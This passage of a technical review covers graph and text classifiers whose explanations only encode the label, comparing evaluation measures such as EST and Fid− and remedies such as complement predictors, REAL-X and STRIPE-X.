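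A measure that rejected everything would score perfectly on this benchmark, so the researchers also tested explanations that contain all the necessary information. On RBGV, these explanations included every red node of a negative graph or every blue node of a positive one. EST rejected about 1 per cent of them, while Suf rejected 76 to 93 per cent.

Azzolin and colleagues conclude that Suf is too aggressive, but many of its rejections may be correct by its own standard. Suppose the explanation is the 12 red nodes, and the other graph has 40 red nodes in its explanation and 30 blue nodes in its complement. The swap produces a graph with 12 red and 30 blue nodes, whose correct label is positive. The 12 red nodes are sufficient only if the test deletes nodes without adding new ones.

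### What EST can miss

EST's rate of about 50 per cent on RBGV is probably due to its limited search. With 12 red and 8 blue nodes, deleting nodes at random flips the majority 13 per cent of the time, so 50 attempts will almost certainly find a flip. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, only about one random deletion in 700,000 flips the majority, even though deleting 41 red nodes would be enough. For GSAT on RBGV, a larger budget raised EST's rate to about 65 per cent, while the other measures either did not improve or levelled off at around 17 per cent. Deleting one kind of node at a time might find these flips in far fewer attempts.

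Like other measures that alter the graph, EST can reject a faithful explanation because the altered graph is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms because they consider it worse to certify a misleading explanation. A rejection is therefore a reason to examine the explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove that the subgraph is only a code for the label.

EST does not detect redundancy, so the whole graph always passes. In the example, the green node is irrelevant, but a subgraph containing it and all 12 red nodes also passes, because the eight blue nodes can never outnumber the red ones.

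If EST could try every deletion, it would accept all prime implicants. It would reject any minimal explanation that is not a prime implicant, and any subgraph that does not preserve the label. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether a prime implicant can be degenerate.

### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

The researchers then trained models with their usual losses and nothing to steer them towards irrelevant nodes, but they chose settings that favour small explanations. For SMGNN on the MNIST images, they made the weight of the size penalty 100 times as large as in their standard runs. For DIR, they reduced the share of nodes it keeps from 50 to 1 per cent on RBGV and from 60 to 10 per cent on the sentences.

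All figures below are averages over training runs, in per cent. The last column describes examples, in most cases from a single run.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN on RBGV | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| DIR on RBGV | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | Violet node or one blue node |
| GSAT on RBGV | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | One red or one blue node |
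| SMGNN on MNIST superpixels | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background |
| GSAT on MNIST superpixels | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit and some background |
| SMGNN on Mutagenicity | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | Single carbon and hydrogen atoms |
| GSAT on Mutagenicity | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | Single carbon and nitrogen atoms |
| DIR on sentences | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation and stop words |
| SMGNN on sentences | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |
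| GSAT on sentences | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |

The contrast is clearest on the MNIST images. SMGNN classified most digits correctly while highlighting the background, and its explanation AUC of 43.2 was below chance. GSAT highlighted the digit, with an AUC of 82.5. However, SMGNN's scores sometimes collapsed to around zero on this data set, and the researchers rescaled them before choosing which nodes to display. The highlighted background may therefore have scored only slightly higher than the digit. The explanation was still misleading, because EST could change almost every prediction without touching the highlighted nodes.

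The theorem does not cover DIR, but DIR produced similar explanations when it selected a very small share of nodes. In one run on the sentences, it highlighted the comma and full stop for the negative class and often stop words (such as "the") for the positive class. EST rejected two of the paper's three punctuation examples, and Fid− and RFid− rejected none. The researchers had added the same two isolated symbols to every sentence, which makes a code easier to form than in normal text. They had also given the symbols fixed vectors, so the symbols could not carry information about the surrounding words.

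An empty explanation can also signal the label if the classifier learns to predict "positive" when it receives nothing. One SMGNN run on RBGV gave every node in positive graphs a score of zero.

Other rejected explanations were less extreme. GSAT's single red or blue node has a relevant colour, but it doesn't show that the model needs all the nodes to find the majority colour. In that run, EST rejected 58.7 per cent of the explanations and Fid− rejected 0.9 per cent. On Mutagenicity, single atoms are hard to judge by eye because nobody fully knows what makes the molecules mutagenic. But one SMGNN run gave the same explanation for molecules of both classes, so the highlighted atoms alone cannot have determined the label.

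A low rejection rate does not guarantee a useful explanation either. GSAT had a rejection rate of 0.0 per cent on the sentences because it highlighted every word, which is a sufficient explanation but does not help the reader.

No architecture was reliable across datasets. SMGNN did well on the sentences and failed on the MNIST images, while GSAT did well on the MNIST images and poorly on Mutagenicity. These results also suggest that strengthening the conciseness penalty to remove redundancy is risky, because an explanation pushed to be very small may lose the evidence and keep only a code for the label.

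### Label codes in text and images

Researchers had already found this failure in text models that select a few words, called a rationale, and classify the text from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls it degeneration. In its example, the model selects the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one, so the word's position signals the label, whatever the word is. In a similar example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the model selects a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that selecting meaningless words is a more severe problem in models built on pretrained language models.

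A selection that only signals the label can also look like a good reason for it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a model that decides a text is negative because of the word "Iran" and then selects "disappointed" as its rationale. A reader would find "disappointed" convincing and would not learn that the decision was based on "Iran".

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case with images in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. A method called L2X selected one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its classifier identified 96.0 per cent of the digits from that pixel. The choice of pixel can signal the digit because every image has the same pixel positions, and there are more than enough to give each of the ten digits its own. The paper also proves that, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least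 as many features as classes, the best solution under a size penalty selects at most one feature.

To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on random subsets of pixels. It was not trained on the selector's choices, so it could not learn the code. EVAL-X identified only 11.4 per cent of the digits from the single pixels L2X selected, which is close to guessing. Training a new classifier on the selected pixels would not have exposed the code, because that classifier would have learned it too.

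Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this idea in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which part the model selected gives more information about the label than the content of that part does. In RBGV, the label can be identified with certainty from the fact that the extractor selected the green node, even though the presence of a green node in the graph gives no information about the label.

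### Remedies and their limits

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third model, a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector gets a penalty of

max( 0, L(R) − L(C) + h )

where L(R) is the classification loss from the rationale, L(C) is the loss from the remaining words and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only if the remaining words predict the label clearly worse than the rationale does. Unlike CAL's classifier for the complement, this one tries to find the label, so it gains nothing by ignoring the evidence.

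The paper tested this on beer reviews, using a selector that first predicts the label and then chooses words to match, which makes a code especially easy to form. Without the penalty, the model was 87.0 per cent accurate, but a separate classifier reached 85.8 per cent using only the words left out. It reached 83.1 per cent on the words left out by a random selection, so the selector had removed less of the evidence than a random selection would. With the penalty, the model's accuracy was 85.3 per cent, and accuracy from the remaining words fell to 73.6 per cent. This is an improvement, although a good deal of the evidence was still outside the rationale.

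Azzolin and colleagues object that the penalty encourages a model to include everything that correlates with the label. In biphenyl, the explanation would have to contain both benzene rings, although either one is enough. They also regard DIR as having a similar safeguard, yet its explanations select punctuation, which suggests that such safeguards may not be enough.

REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, prevents the classifier from learning a code by training it only on random subsets of the features. It then trains the selector to find features that this classifier can use. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8 per cent when measured with its own classifier and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked its explanations of chest X-rays well ahead of those from three other methods.

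Puli and colleagues show that a restricted explanation can still encode the label in its choice of inputs. Suppose a colour on the left of an image determines whether the upper or the lower animal picture sets the label. A model that may show only one patch can use the colour to choose the right picture and then leave the colour out. REAL-X did this on the whole data set, and EVAL-X scored this encoding explanation better than a non-encoding one that always showed the same patch. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, penalises the information that the selection itself carries, and it ranked the two correctly. However, it depends on two learned models, so poor estimates can still make its scores wrong.

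These methods are difficult to transfer to graphs. Azzolin and colleagues point out that randomly deleting nodes can change the correct label, as it does 13 per cent of the time with 12 red and 8 blue nodes. The training signal would then be contradictory. In an image, a special value can mark each hidden pixel, so the classifier can detect that something is missing. Deleting a node leaves no such marker, and the remaining graph can look exactly like an unaltered graph with the opposite label. Keeping the node but blanking its colour might avoid this, although the edges would still reveal part of the structure.

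*FR* (2022) proposes a simpler remedy for text, in which the selector and predictor share one encoder, and reports that this prevents degeneration as long as accuracy is high. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) says FR improves results the most among methods of this kind, but also cites an argument that some existing remedies cannot guarantee success. Azzolin and colleagues note that GSAT already shares an encoder and still gave misleading explanations on RBGV and Mutagenicity. These failures were mostly the milder cases, so sharing an encoder may help but doesn't guarantee success.

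*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* makes models compete to select convincing evidence for each class. A comma can't serve as evidence for a class if a competing model can just as easily select one from a text of the opposite class. Azzolin and colleagues expect this method to work poorly with many classes, because each class needs three models and this kind of competition is hard to balance.

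### Stable and still degenerate

A label code can be perfectly stable within one model. Suppose the extractor gives the green node a score of 1 and all other nodes 0.7, and the second pass scales each node by its score. The 12 red nodes then count as 8.4 and the 8 blue nodes as 5.6. Red is still in the majority, so the extractor selects the green node again and the two masks are identical. The fine-tuning term that Tai and colleagues use to improve self-consistency would be zero, so it would not discourage the code.

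A hard mask makes the second pass slightly more revealing. The extractor selects the green node again if that is the only node left. But if only the violet node is left, the red and blue counts are tied at zero, and the extractor would need the missing green node for a tie. An extractor could avoid even this inconsistency by learning to select whichever of the two nodes is left.

Small changes to the input do not reveal the code either. Adding edges does not change the counts, and removing one red node from 12 still leaves red in the majority. The explanation changes only when the label changes, and input stability compares only graphs with the same prediction, so the model would get a perfect score.

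Other label codes are unstable. Azzolin and colleagues describe a model that signals "positive" with either a star or a triangle and selects the smaller one if both are present. Adding an edge between two tips of the star creates a triangle, so the explanation changes although the label does not. An input stability test would flag this model and pass the one with the green node, even though their explanations are equally uninformative.

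Retraining has a better chance of exposing the green and violet code, because different runs can give the nodes opposite meanings. If each of ten runs ended up with one of the two codes at random, the chance of all ten agreeing would be only 1 in 512. But if the architecture or the starting weights make one code more likely, every run may select the same irrelevant node, and their agreement would look like evidence that the node matters.
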